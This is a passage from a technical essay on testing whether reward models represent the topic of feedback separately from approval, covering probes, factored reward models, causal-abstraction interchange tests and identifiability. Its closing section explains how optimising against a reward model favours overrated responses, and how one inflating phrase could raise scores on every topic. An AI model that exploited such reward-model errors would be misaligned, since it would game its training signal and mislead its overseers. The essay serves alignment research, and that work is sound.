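Even the best correlation, 0.093, is weak. Ignoring ties, it means the probe orders about 55 per cent of word pairs correctly, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. The probe predicts the signs much better, but the experimenters supplied them in its training labels. Good and bad words probably have distinguishable activations in an untuned language model too.

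The weak correlation has at least three possible explanations. The probe may have missed information in the activations. The models may never have learned the finer gradations, which would fit the finding that predictions were worse for words the tuned models rarely produced. Or distance may be a poor label, since an unusual word can move the activations a long way without being especially good or bad. Knowing the training signal doesn't show which explanation is right, because nobody knows how much of the dictionary the models learned.

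The researchers also used pairs of preferred and rejected responses to tune one set of models to be helpful and harmless and another to be toxic. Probes distinguished favourable from unfavourable text with at least 99.8 per cent accuracy in both sets. Llama 3 had produced the text by rewriting existing examples to be better or worse, so the contrast may have been easier to detect than in the original human comparisons.

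For the toxic models, the researchers swapped the favourable and unfavourable labels. A probe can learn a two-way classification equally accurately with its labels swapped, so the two sets would give similar accuracies even if tuning had changed nothing inside the models.

The toxic models could still help distinguish valence from approval, because an insult is unpleasant in both tasks but earns a reward in only one. An experimenter could train a probe on a helpful model and apply it unchanged to a toxic model tuned from the same initial model. The probe's output on insults should reverse if it tracks approval and stay the same if it tracks valence. This test works only if the two models' activations remain similar enough after tuning for one probe to fit both.

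### Reward models with a built-in split

Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF*, built a response-scoring model called CausalRM. It takes the last activation $h$ of a language model and encodes it as two lists of numbers, $z^{c}$ with 128 entries and $z^{nc}$ with 512. The first is meant to hold what should affect the reward and the second everything else, such as length and style. The reward head reads only the first:

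$$r = w^{\top} z^{c}.$$

Three other parts of the training affect which information goes into each list. A decoder has to rebuild $h$ from the two lists together, which discourages the encoder from discarding information. A penalty limits how much information each list can carry. An *adversary*, a second linear head, learns to predict people's choices from $z^{nc}$, while the encoder learns to make those predictions fail.

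To test the model against a known shortcut, Yang and colleagues put the phrase "Sure, here is the response:" in front of 80 per cent of preferred responses and 20 per cent of rejected ones in the training data. In the test data, they added it to both kinds of response at the same rate, 30 per cent. They compared CausalRM with an ordinary reward model and with one that limits information but has no split:

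| Measure | Ordinary model | Information limit only | CausalRM |
|---|---|---|---|
| accuracy on dialogue, clean training data | 70.6% | 70.8% | 72.3% |
| accuracy on dialogue, planted phrase | 59.2% | 66.8% | 70.6% |
| accuracy on mathematics, new datasets | 83.0% | 82.5% | 85.6% |
| score falls when a correct final answer is made wrong | 65.0% | 29.1% | 86.1% |

CausalRM's scores also varied less with length. Across groups of mathematics answers of different lengths, the average score had a standard deviation of 0.03, compared with 0.14 for the model without the split.

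This split does not separate topic from approval. If people tend to prefer responses about dogs, the topic helps predict their choices, so the training objective favors keeping it in $z^{c}$. The planted phrase belongs in $z^{nc}$, but it also predicts choices in the altered data, so the adversary pushes it out of $z^{nc}$.

The improvement must therefore come from something else. The information limit alone accounts for 7.6 of the 11.4 points that CausalRM gains over the ordinary model on the planted phrase. Yang and colleagues suggest that the second list makes it easier to keep irrelevant variation out of the reward head. They also prove that the reward-relevant factors can be recovered in principle, but the proof requires data from several environments in which the irrelevant factors vary, and their training objective doesn't use any information about environments.

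These checks all concern the model's scores. Changing $z^{nc}$ can't change the reward, because the head doesn't take it as input, so that part of the separation is certain. Probing both lists for the planted phrase would help show what each one contains. The probes should include a nonlinear one, since the adversary is only linear.

Hwang and colleagues, whose method learns from a person's choice and stated reason, planted a confound in a robot task. The robot had to handle the larger of two cubes. The larger cube was always red in some tasks and always blue in others, and every reason was that the cube is larger. The experimenters then swapped the colours and measured how often the learned reward still favoured handling the larger cube. These are the results for the picking task:

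| Input to the reward model | Choices only, one task | Choices only, several tasks | Choices and reasons, several tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| numerical description, two tasks | 54.0% | 60.0% | 82.0% |
| camera images, two tasks | 16.7% | 16.7% | 70.7% |
| camera images, four tasks | 16.7% | 53.3% | 96.0% |

An accuracy of 16.7 per cent is far below chance, so the model must have learned to follow colour. In the last row, combining tasks with opposite colours raised accuracy even without reasons, and adding the reasons raised it much further.

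The method has one part along the stated reason and one at right angles to it. These separate what the person mentioned from everything else, so neither part corresponds to approval alone.

The two parts are at right angles by construction, but the information each one carries depends on training. The network could satisfy the loss by encoding colour along the "larger" direction, at least within one task, because colour predicts the choice equally well there. The swapped-colour results suggest, indirectly, that it mostly doesn't. A more direct check would change only the size of a cube, then only its colour, and measure the part of the reward that lies along the reason each time.

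Hwang, Forsey-Smerek and colleagues (2025), in *Masked IRL*, used language to tell a robot arm which features matter when it carries a mug. Each simulated user gave five features, such as distance from a laptop, a weight of 1, −1 or 0, with at least one nonzero, which makes $3^5 - 1 = 242$ possible preferences. This provides an unusually clear ground truth, because the nonzero weights mark the topic and their signs give the approval.

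A language model reads an instruction such as "Stay away from the laptop" and marks which of 19 numbers describing the scene are relevant. The reward network learns from demonstrations, and a penalty discourages its output from changing when random noise alters an irrelevant number:

$$\sum_{j}(1-m_j)\,\big|\,r(s^{(j)}) - r(s)\,\big|,$$

where $m_j$ is 1 if number $j$ is relevant and $s^{(j)}$ is the scene with noise added to that number. The method needed far fewer demonstrations than training without the penalty, which took 4.7 times as many on average to reach similar performance.

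The researchers directly tested how well the system identified what feedback was about. With clear instructions, the language model marked every relevant number, but about 21 per cent of the numbers it marked were irrelevant. With vague instructions such as "Stay away", that share rose to 47 per cent. On data from a real robot, the learned reward also varied less than those of competing methods when noise altered irrelevant numbers. The penalty trains the reward to ignore such changes, so this result confirms that the training worked on new data.

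This design does not represent approval separately. "Stay close to the laptop" and "Stay away from the laptop" should produce the same marks, so the reward network has to learn the difference from the demonstrations and the full instruction, which it also receives. An experimenter could use the 242 known preferences for a stronger test by leaving out every instruction to stay close to the laptop, training on instructions to stay away from it and on both kinds of instruction for other objects, and then checking whether the network gets the missing combination right.

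The system in *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* comes closest to separating topic from approval. When a user says "Don't spill coffee on my laptop!", a language model adds the laptop to the list of features that matter. Demonstrations then set the feature's weight, including whether the robot should approach or avoid the laptop. The resulting behaviour had average scores of 0.91 to 1.00 in seven navigation scenarios, where 1 is the best possible score.

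The method assumes the separation by treating a correction as evidence only about the features, not their weights. The paper acknowledges that "Stay even further away from the laptop" is about both, and that the system ignores the part about the weight. No network in this system has to separate topic from approval within one comment, because the two come from different kinds of feedback.

### A recipe for validating the tests

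None of these systems is a ready-made control for a test of separation, but small hand-built networks can serve as controls. Four such networks could each read comments that praise or criticise topic A or B and output a weight for that topic. The first would multiply separate topic and approval variables. The second would do the same and add a fixed bonus for topic B.

In the third network, the topic shifts the approval signal. The signal's reading is $s + 2t$, where $s$ is 1 for praise and −1 for criticism, and $t$ is 1 for topic A and −1 for topic B. The reading is 3 for praise of A, 1 for criticism of A, −1 for praise of B, and −3 for criticism of B. The network outputs this reading as the weight. The fourth is a lookup network.

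The earlier sections' tests should give these results, where $F$ is the share of a text edit's effect that an internal swap of approval signals reproduces:

| Built network | Factorial test on outputs | Approval probe trained on A, tested on B | $F$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| separate variables | pass | 100% | 1 |
| separate variables, bonus for B | fail | 100% | 1 |
| approval signal shifted by topic | fail | 50% | 3 |
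| lookup | pass | 50% | 0 |

For the third network, a probe trained on A puts its threshold at 2 and classifies every comment on B as criticism. If a text praises A and criticises B, the weights differ by 6. Rewriting the text to reverse the judgements reduces the difference to 2. Swapping the internal readings instead changes it to −6, so $F = (6+6)/(6-2) = 3$.

The second network has an unwanted topic effect even though its approval signal is clean, so the tests correctly give different results for it. Because each combination of results indicates a different structure, reporting every result is more useful than combining them into one verdict.

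Hand-built networks are much simpler than trained ones, so the next stage is to plant correlations of known strength in training data:

1. For a feedback-reading model, divide the topics into two equal groups. Make a share $q$ of the comments on the first group favourable and a share $1-q$ of those on the second. The correlation between group and approval is then $2q-1$. Use values of $q$ from 0.5, which plants nothing, to 1, which reproduces the perfect link in the ambiance reviews. Keep length, wording and strength of feeling the same across groups.

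2. For a response-scoring model, add a neutral sentence about one topic to a share $q$ of preferred responses and $1-q$ of rejected ones, independently of each other and of the content. Only the preferred response mentions the topic in $q^2$ of pairs, and only the rejected one in $(1-q)^2$. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a model that fits these data perfectly gives the topic a bonus of

$$\ln\frac{q^2}{(1-q)^2} = 2\ln\frac{q}{1-q},$$

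which is 0.8 points when $q$ is 0.6, 2.8 when it is 0.8, and 4.4 when it is 0.9.

3. Train perhaps 20 networks at each strength from different random starting points. Measure how much each one relies on the topic, using balanced text that the later tests won't use. For a response-scoring model, this is the average change in score when the sentence is added, which the experimenter can compare with the predicted bonus. Record networks that never learned the link separately, since there is nothing in them to detect.

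4. Have one person train the networks and another test them. The tester receives the hand-built and trained networks in random order, without the training data, and fixes every threshold in advance on a separate batch. To hide the structure of the hand-built networks, the builder can apply a random rotation to a hidden layer's activations and adjust the next layer's weights to undo it. This leaves the outputs and the accuracy of linear probes unchanged, but the tester can no longer read the answer from individual units.

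5. For each test and each strength, report how often the test flagged a network that relied on the topic. Report how often it flagged networks trained with $q$ at 0.5 and hand-built networks with separate variables, since these are false alarms.

A trained network may add a fixed bonus based on the topic, as the second hand-built network does. Such a network should pass the probe and the swap, so a low detection rate for those two tests isn't necessarily a fault. The factorial test should detect the bonus in either network.

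With 20 networks per strength, the estimated rates will be rough. If a test catches 18 of 20, the 95 per cent confidence interval for its detection rate runs from about 70 to 97 per cent. A test with no false alarms in 20 networks could still have a false-alarm rate as high as 14 per cent. Reporting the weakest correlation that each test catches reliably would also be useful, because links between topic and approval in real preference data may be much weaker than the perfect one in the ambiance reviews.

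## What a match with the hand-designed split would show

Suppose every test came out well, and a trained network did use one variable for what a comment is about and another for whether it approves. The designer would have arrived at these two variables by thinking about how people give feedback, and the network by learning to predict what teachers want. An obvious explanation is that feedback itself has this structure, so any learner that gets good at reading it ends up with the split. The split would then be more than a convenient way to build a model, and one could expect to find it in networks that nobody designed to have it.

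The strength of a match as evidence depends on how independently the learned and hand-designed splits arose. If the network would have ended up with the split anyway, for reasons unrelated to the structure of feedback, finding it there is weak evidence about that structure.

### Other places the split could come from

In the robot game, the training data nearly imposed the split. To rewrite each episode under all 36 codes, Sumers and colleagues needed a list of the words that name colours and shapes. They swapped those words and left words like "good" and "bad" unchanged, so the rewriting already divided the vocabulary into topic and approval, as the hand-designed split does.

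The consequences are stronger than they look. Take comments that name one colour $k$ with an evaluation $s$, keep the robot's record the same for every colour, and average the network's weights over shapes. Under squared error, the best prediction is the average of the correct weights for that message. Swapping colours leaves the rewritten dataset unchanged, so this average must treat all colours alike:

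$$w_j(k,s) = \begin{cases} g(s) & \text{if } j = k \\ h(s) & \text{if } j \neq k \end{cases}$$

with the same $g$ and $h$ for every colour. The factorial test records only the weight of the named colour, so every row of its table is $g(s)$ and the table has rank one. A network that fits these data well will pass the test whatever happens inside it. The training target also had one weight per feature, so the designers supplied the list of possible topics as well. A fairer test of convergence would train on a large set of comments that nobody had rewritten.

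Most reward models start from a pretrained language model, which may already contain the split. The ten reward models in which Christian and colleagues found inherited value biases came from only two families of language model, so if all ten shared a split, that would be closer to two independent findings than to ten. It would still be interesting, because nobody designed the language models to separate topic from approval either, but it would be a finding about human language in general, and preference training might have contributed nothing. Comparisons with the original language model, and with a reward model trained from random weights, would help show whether the split comes from pretraining or from preference training.

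The probe is a third possible source of a match. The designer supplies its labels, so it tests only for variables the designer had in mind. One safeguard is to probe for a division that nobody would propose. There are three ways to sort "pink is good", "pink is bad", "blue is good" and "blue is bad" into two pairs: by colour, by evaluation, or by putting "pink is good" with "blue is bad". If a layer holds only colour and approval, each in its own coordinate, a linear probe can read the first two divisions but not the third. In the lookup layer it can read all three. A match supports convergence only if the designer's division is easier to find than the alternatives.

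### What the outputs leave undetermined

Even a network that multiplies two internal numbers to get the right answer needn't have the designer's two numbers. If the output is a topic value $t$ times an approval value $a$, then for any nonzero $c$

$$t\,a = \frac{t}{c}\,(c\,a).$$

Doubling every approval value and halving every topic value leaves the outputs unchanged. Setting $c=-1$ flips the sign of both, so the approval variable measures disapproval instead. Neither change matters much, because one clearly favourable comment is enough to fix the sign and the scale.

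The problem is more serious when $c$ varies with the topic. Here are two networks that both produce the outputs of the separated model in the earlier factorial test:

| Comment | First network, $t \times a$ | Second network, $t \times a$ | Output of both |
|---|---|---|---|
| "pink is great" | 1 × 8 | 1 × 8 | 8 |
| "pink is poor" | 1 × (−4) | 1 × (−4) | −4 |
| "blue is great" | 0.75 × 8 | −0.75 × (−8) | 6 |
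| "blue is poor" | 0.75 × (−4) | −0.75 × 4 | −3 |

The second network uses $c=1$ for pink and $c=-1$ for blue. Its approval variable is negative for praise of blue, so an approval probe trained on pink would misclassify every comment about blue. More generally, applying any invertible function to a layer's activations leaves the network's outputs unchanged if the next layer undoes it.

This is a problem of *identifiability*, or whether the evidence is compatible with only one answer. In *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018) considered data generated from several independent hidden factors, such as the shape and position of an object in a picture. They proved that for any such set of factors, infinitely many other sets produce exactly the same data, and that changing one original factor changes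 every factor in these other sets. For example, if two independent, normally distributed factors $z_1$ and $z_2$ have equal variance, the mixtures $(z_1+z_2)/\sqrt2$ and $(z_1-z_2)/\sqrt2$ are also independent and have the same distribution, so no amount of data can show which pair is the real one.

The theorem covers learning without labels. Reward models do get labels, but these are for the final weights or preferences rather than for topic and approval, so they leave the same kind of freedom.

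Extra assumptions can remove this ambiguity. In the example, requiring "great" to give the same approval value for every topic is enough. Then $c$ can't vary with the topic, and only one overall scale and sign remain free. Locatello and colleagues list other options from earlier work, including labels for some factors, known relations between examples, and explicit restrictions on the model. If the data are a linear mixture of independent factors that aren't normally distributed, the factors can be recovered without labels.

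Pairs of feedback like "pink is great" and "blue is great" are known to share an evaluation. Using such pairs to analyse a finished network doesn't weaken the convergence argument, but training the network on them would, because the designer would then have chosen which variable it learns.

Locatello and colleagues also trained more than 12,000 models with six methods meant to make models represent different factors separately. The random starting point and training settings mattered more than the method, and the researchers could not pick out the good models without labels for the true factors. These were image models, but the result is a reason to train many reward models from different starting points before treating one match as typical.

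### The interchange test

*Causal abstraction* is a stricter standard than probing. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) defends it as an account of what it takes for a system to carry out a particular computation. The experimenter writes the proposed algorithm as a set of variables that affect one another and assigns each variable to a part of the network. The network implements the algorithm if changing any of those parts has the same effect as changing the corresponding variable. In the formal theory in *Causal Abstraction* (2023), a part can be a direction spread over many neurons.

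The usual change is an *interchange*, a form of patching that gives one part of the network its value from a different input. For a model that reads feedback, the algorithm has two variables, topic and approval. It outputs the approval as the weight for the topic and 0 for the other colour. Let the network read "yellow is bad", and copy values from its run on "blue is good":

| Copied from "blue is good" | Algorithm and factored network | Lookup network |
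|---|---|---|
| nothing | yellow −1, blue 0 | yellow −1, blue 0 |
| approval | yellow 1, blue 0 | yellow 0, blue 1 |
| topic | yellow 0, blue −1 | yellow −1, blue 0 |
| topic and approval | yellow 0, blue 1 | yellow 0, blue 1 |

For the lookup network, the approval direction runs from the two "bad" units to the two "good" ones, and the topic direction runs from the blue units to the yellow ones. The network fails both single swaps and passes the double swap only because copying both directions replaces the whole comment.

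No other linear choice of directions would make the swaps work in the lookup network. Its output is a linear function of this layer, so the effect of a linear swap depends only on the difference between the two activations. Copying approval from "blue is bad" into "yellow is bad" should change nothing, because both comments disapprove. Copying approval from "blue is good" into either comment must then have the same effect. But under the algorithm, it should raise yellow's weight in "yellow is bad" and blue's weight in "blue is bad".

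Researchers summarise such tests by *interchange intervention accuracy*, the share of swaps after which the network and the algorithm agree. *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (2021) describes a small logic network that answers all four possible inputs correctly but scores only 81.25 per cent, because it disagrees with the algorithm after 6 of the 32 possible swaps. Training the network on the swaps themselves raised the score to 100 per cent without changing its answers. Designers can therefore install a structure by training on swaps, and finding that structure later would not be a discovery.

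Large networks rarely score 100 per cent, so *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) treats the score as a matter of degree. But an average can hide a systematic failure. If one comment in twenty criticises a named feature, and every swap involving such a comment fails, random pairs will still succeed about 90 per cent of the time ($0.95^2$). The robot-game network got this kind of comment wrong. *Bucketing the Good Apples* (2026) proposes sorting inputs by whether swaps between them work, which would reveal such a group.

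### When the experimenter's map does the work

To run an interchange test on a real network, the experimenter needs an *alignment map*, an invertible function that translates activations into the algorithm's variables and back. Experimenters usually train this map until the swaps succeed, but a flexible enough map can make them succeed on a network that doesn't implement the algorithm. For the lookup network, a nonlinear map could memorise the four comments. Copying approval into "yellow is bad" would then mean looking up the activation for "yellow is good" and inserting it. Every swap would work, even though the network has no approval variable.

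Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that this problem is general. Under fairly mild assumptions, an unrestricted map can match any network that solves a task to any algorithm that solves it. In one of their experiments, the task was to complete sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to". Nonlinear maps reached 100 per cent interchange accuracy even on language models with random weights, which can't do the task. Linear maps came close to that only on a fully trained model.

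Restricting the map to linear functions helps but doesn't solve the problem. Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Parasite Features*, point out that a linear map can read from one direction and write to another. If $h_b$ is the activation being changed and $h_s$ the one being copied from, the result is

$$h' = h_b + \big(r^{\top}(h_s - h_b)\big)\,w,$$

where $r$ is the direction read and $w$ the direction written. The first might distinguish two topics and the second might push the output towards "positive", even if the network itself never connects them.

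They demonstrated this with topic and sentiment. They gave Llama-3.1-8B, a general language model, sentences such as "The breakfast was impressive and rewarding" and had it name the sentiment, which depends only on the adjectives. Yet they trained a map under which copying the subject's category, food or entertainment, changed the sentiment the model named. On nouns and adjectives absent from the map's training data, copying the category made the intended label 37 times more likely relative to the other label. Someone who saw only this result could conclude that the model uses topic to determine sentiment.

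The same paper suggests two ways to catch such a false match. The first is to delete the dimensions the map uses. In two-digit addition, a trained map seemed to locate the variable for carrying the one, but deleting its two dimensions lowered the model's accuracy only from 99.1 to 98.8 per cent, so the model hardly needed them. The second is to train maps for arbitrary rules. Maps trained to make the same "carry" signal add any number from 1 to 9 to the answer all worked at least 96.6 per cent of the time. An experimenter studying approval could train a map for an absurd rule, such as "comments about food are favourable". If that map works as well as the map for real approval, the real map's success is weak evidence of a true match.

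Several incompatible explanations can pass even a strict test. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained networks small enough to check every possibility. They tested two algorithms against a network that computed whether exactly one of two inputs is true, and found 159 perfect matches between an algorithm and parts of the network. Both algorithms had perfect matches. Fewer than 2 per cent of the networks in their main experiment had only one. The number of matches fell as networks learned more tasks at once, up to about four tasks. That is mildly encouraging for reward models, which have to handle many topics.

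Another approach looks for a *circuit*, a small set of connections that reproduces the model's behaviour when signals from everything else are replaced. Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, compared circuits of equal size found by four automatic methods in language models. In 13.2 to 24.4 per cent of pairs, the circuit with the better standard score did worse at reproducing the model's answers on new prompts. This seems to be partly because replacing signals puts the circuit in unnatural conditions, since restoring some of the original signals reversed 96 of 100 selected errors. For one task, the researchers also made new circuits by swapping some components of a published circuit for the same number of others. Among these, the error rate was 4.4 per cent when the replacement signals came from other prompts and 53.4 per cent when they were zeros. An experimenter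 who isolates a supposed approval circuit should therefore replace signals from the rest of the network with signals from other comments.

Geiger and colleagues acknowledge that loose matching rules let almost any system count as implementing almost any computation, an old problem in the philosophy of mind. They argue that such questions are best explored in connection with generalisation and prediction. For a reward model, this would mean finding the topic and approval directions on some topics, fixing them, and predicting the effect of swaps on other topics. Testing only on new vocabulary is too easy, since the false sentiment map passed that test. The predictions should also cover removal, reversed questions, and combinations of topic and approval left out of the map's training.

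### When a mention is evidence of approval

A good reader of feedback would not always keep topic and approval apart, although strict separation has been the goal so far. For example, a teacher who sends only "pink circles" is probably recommending them. The pragmatic hand-designed model made this assumption and scored higher than the literal one, but Sumers and colleagues tested the assumption only together with the penalty for unmentioned features.

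The inference is sound when people choose what to mention partly according to what they like. Suppose a teacher is equally likely to like or dislike pink circles, and volunteers a comment about a feature three times as often when they like it. A bare mention then makes the odds of approval 3 to 1. Suppose also that "good" is 50 times as likely from a teacher who likes the feature, and "bad" 50 times as likely from one who dislikes it. If liking counts as 1 and disliking as −1, the best estimates of approval are:

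| Comment on pink circles | Teacher was asked about them | Teacher brought them up |
|---|---|---|
| no evaluation | 0 | 0.50 |
| "good" | 0.96 | 0.99 |
| "bad" | −0.96 | −0.89 |

Mentioning the topic raises the estimate by 0.50 when there is no other evidence, but by less than 0.1 once the teacher gives an explicit judgement. A spurious association could instead raise the estimate by the same amount in every cell. The robot-game network's error on negative descriptions was a spurious association of this kind.

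The two columns suggest another test. If the experimenter decides which feature the teacher must discuss, mentioning it should have no effect, because the teacher didn't choose it. The inference should also depend on the speaker. After a few messages from a teacher who mostly gives warnings, a bare "pink circles" should count as a warning. The inference should work the same way for a colour the model has rarely seen, whereas a spurious association is often limited to particular topics, as with ChatGPT's goblins.

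This defence applies mainly to feedback-reading models. When a response-scoring model judges a chatbot's answer, the chatbot's choice of topic is not evidence of what the user likes, so a bonus just for mentioning a topic needs some other justification.

Causal abstraction can accommodate the inference if the experimenter writes it into the algorithm. The algorithm would have a variable for whether the explicit evaluation is favourable, unfavourable or absent, and a rule that treats "absent" as mildly favourable. Copying the evaluation from "pink circles" into "yellow is bad" should then give yellow a positive weight, while a strict product of topic and evaluation predicts 0. A network that follows the pragmatic rule would therefore fail the strict test even if it kept topic and explicit evaluation perfectly separate.

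### Accuracy and safety under optimisation

A network could match the designer's variables and still have an inaccurate approval signal. The swaps in an interchange test use comments whose meaning is plain, such as "yellow is bad". A network could handle every swap correctly and still take a sarcastic "Great job, genius" as praise. It could also read every comment correctly and still learn the wrong preferences, because teachers sometimes misjudge what they want or what the agent did.

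A match would also not make it safe to train a chatbot to maximise the model's score. Suppose each response's score is its true quality plus an independent error, both normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The best-scoring of 100 responses has an average score of about 3.5, and half of that is error. Picking the highest score favours responses that the model overrates, whether the error comes from an entangled signal or from a cleanly separated approval variable that is sometimes wrong. Reinforcement learning selects for high scores much more strongly than picking the best of 100 does, and it can produce kinds of text on which nobody has tested the separation.

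A clean split between topic and approval could make some errors affect more topics. If the model uses one approval variable for every topic, a phrase that inflates that variable can raise scores on all of them, while in a network that entangles the two, the same phrase might raise scores on only a few.
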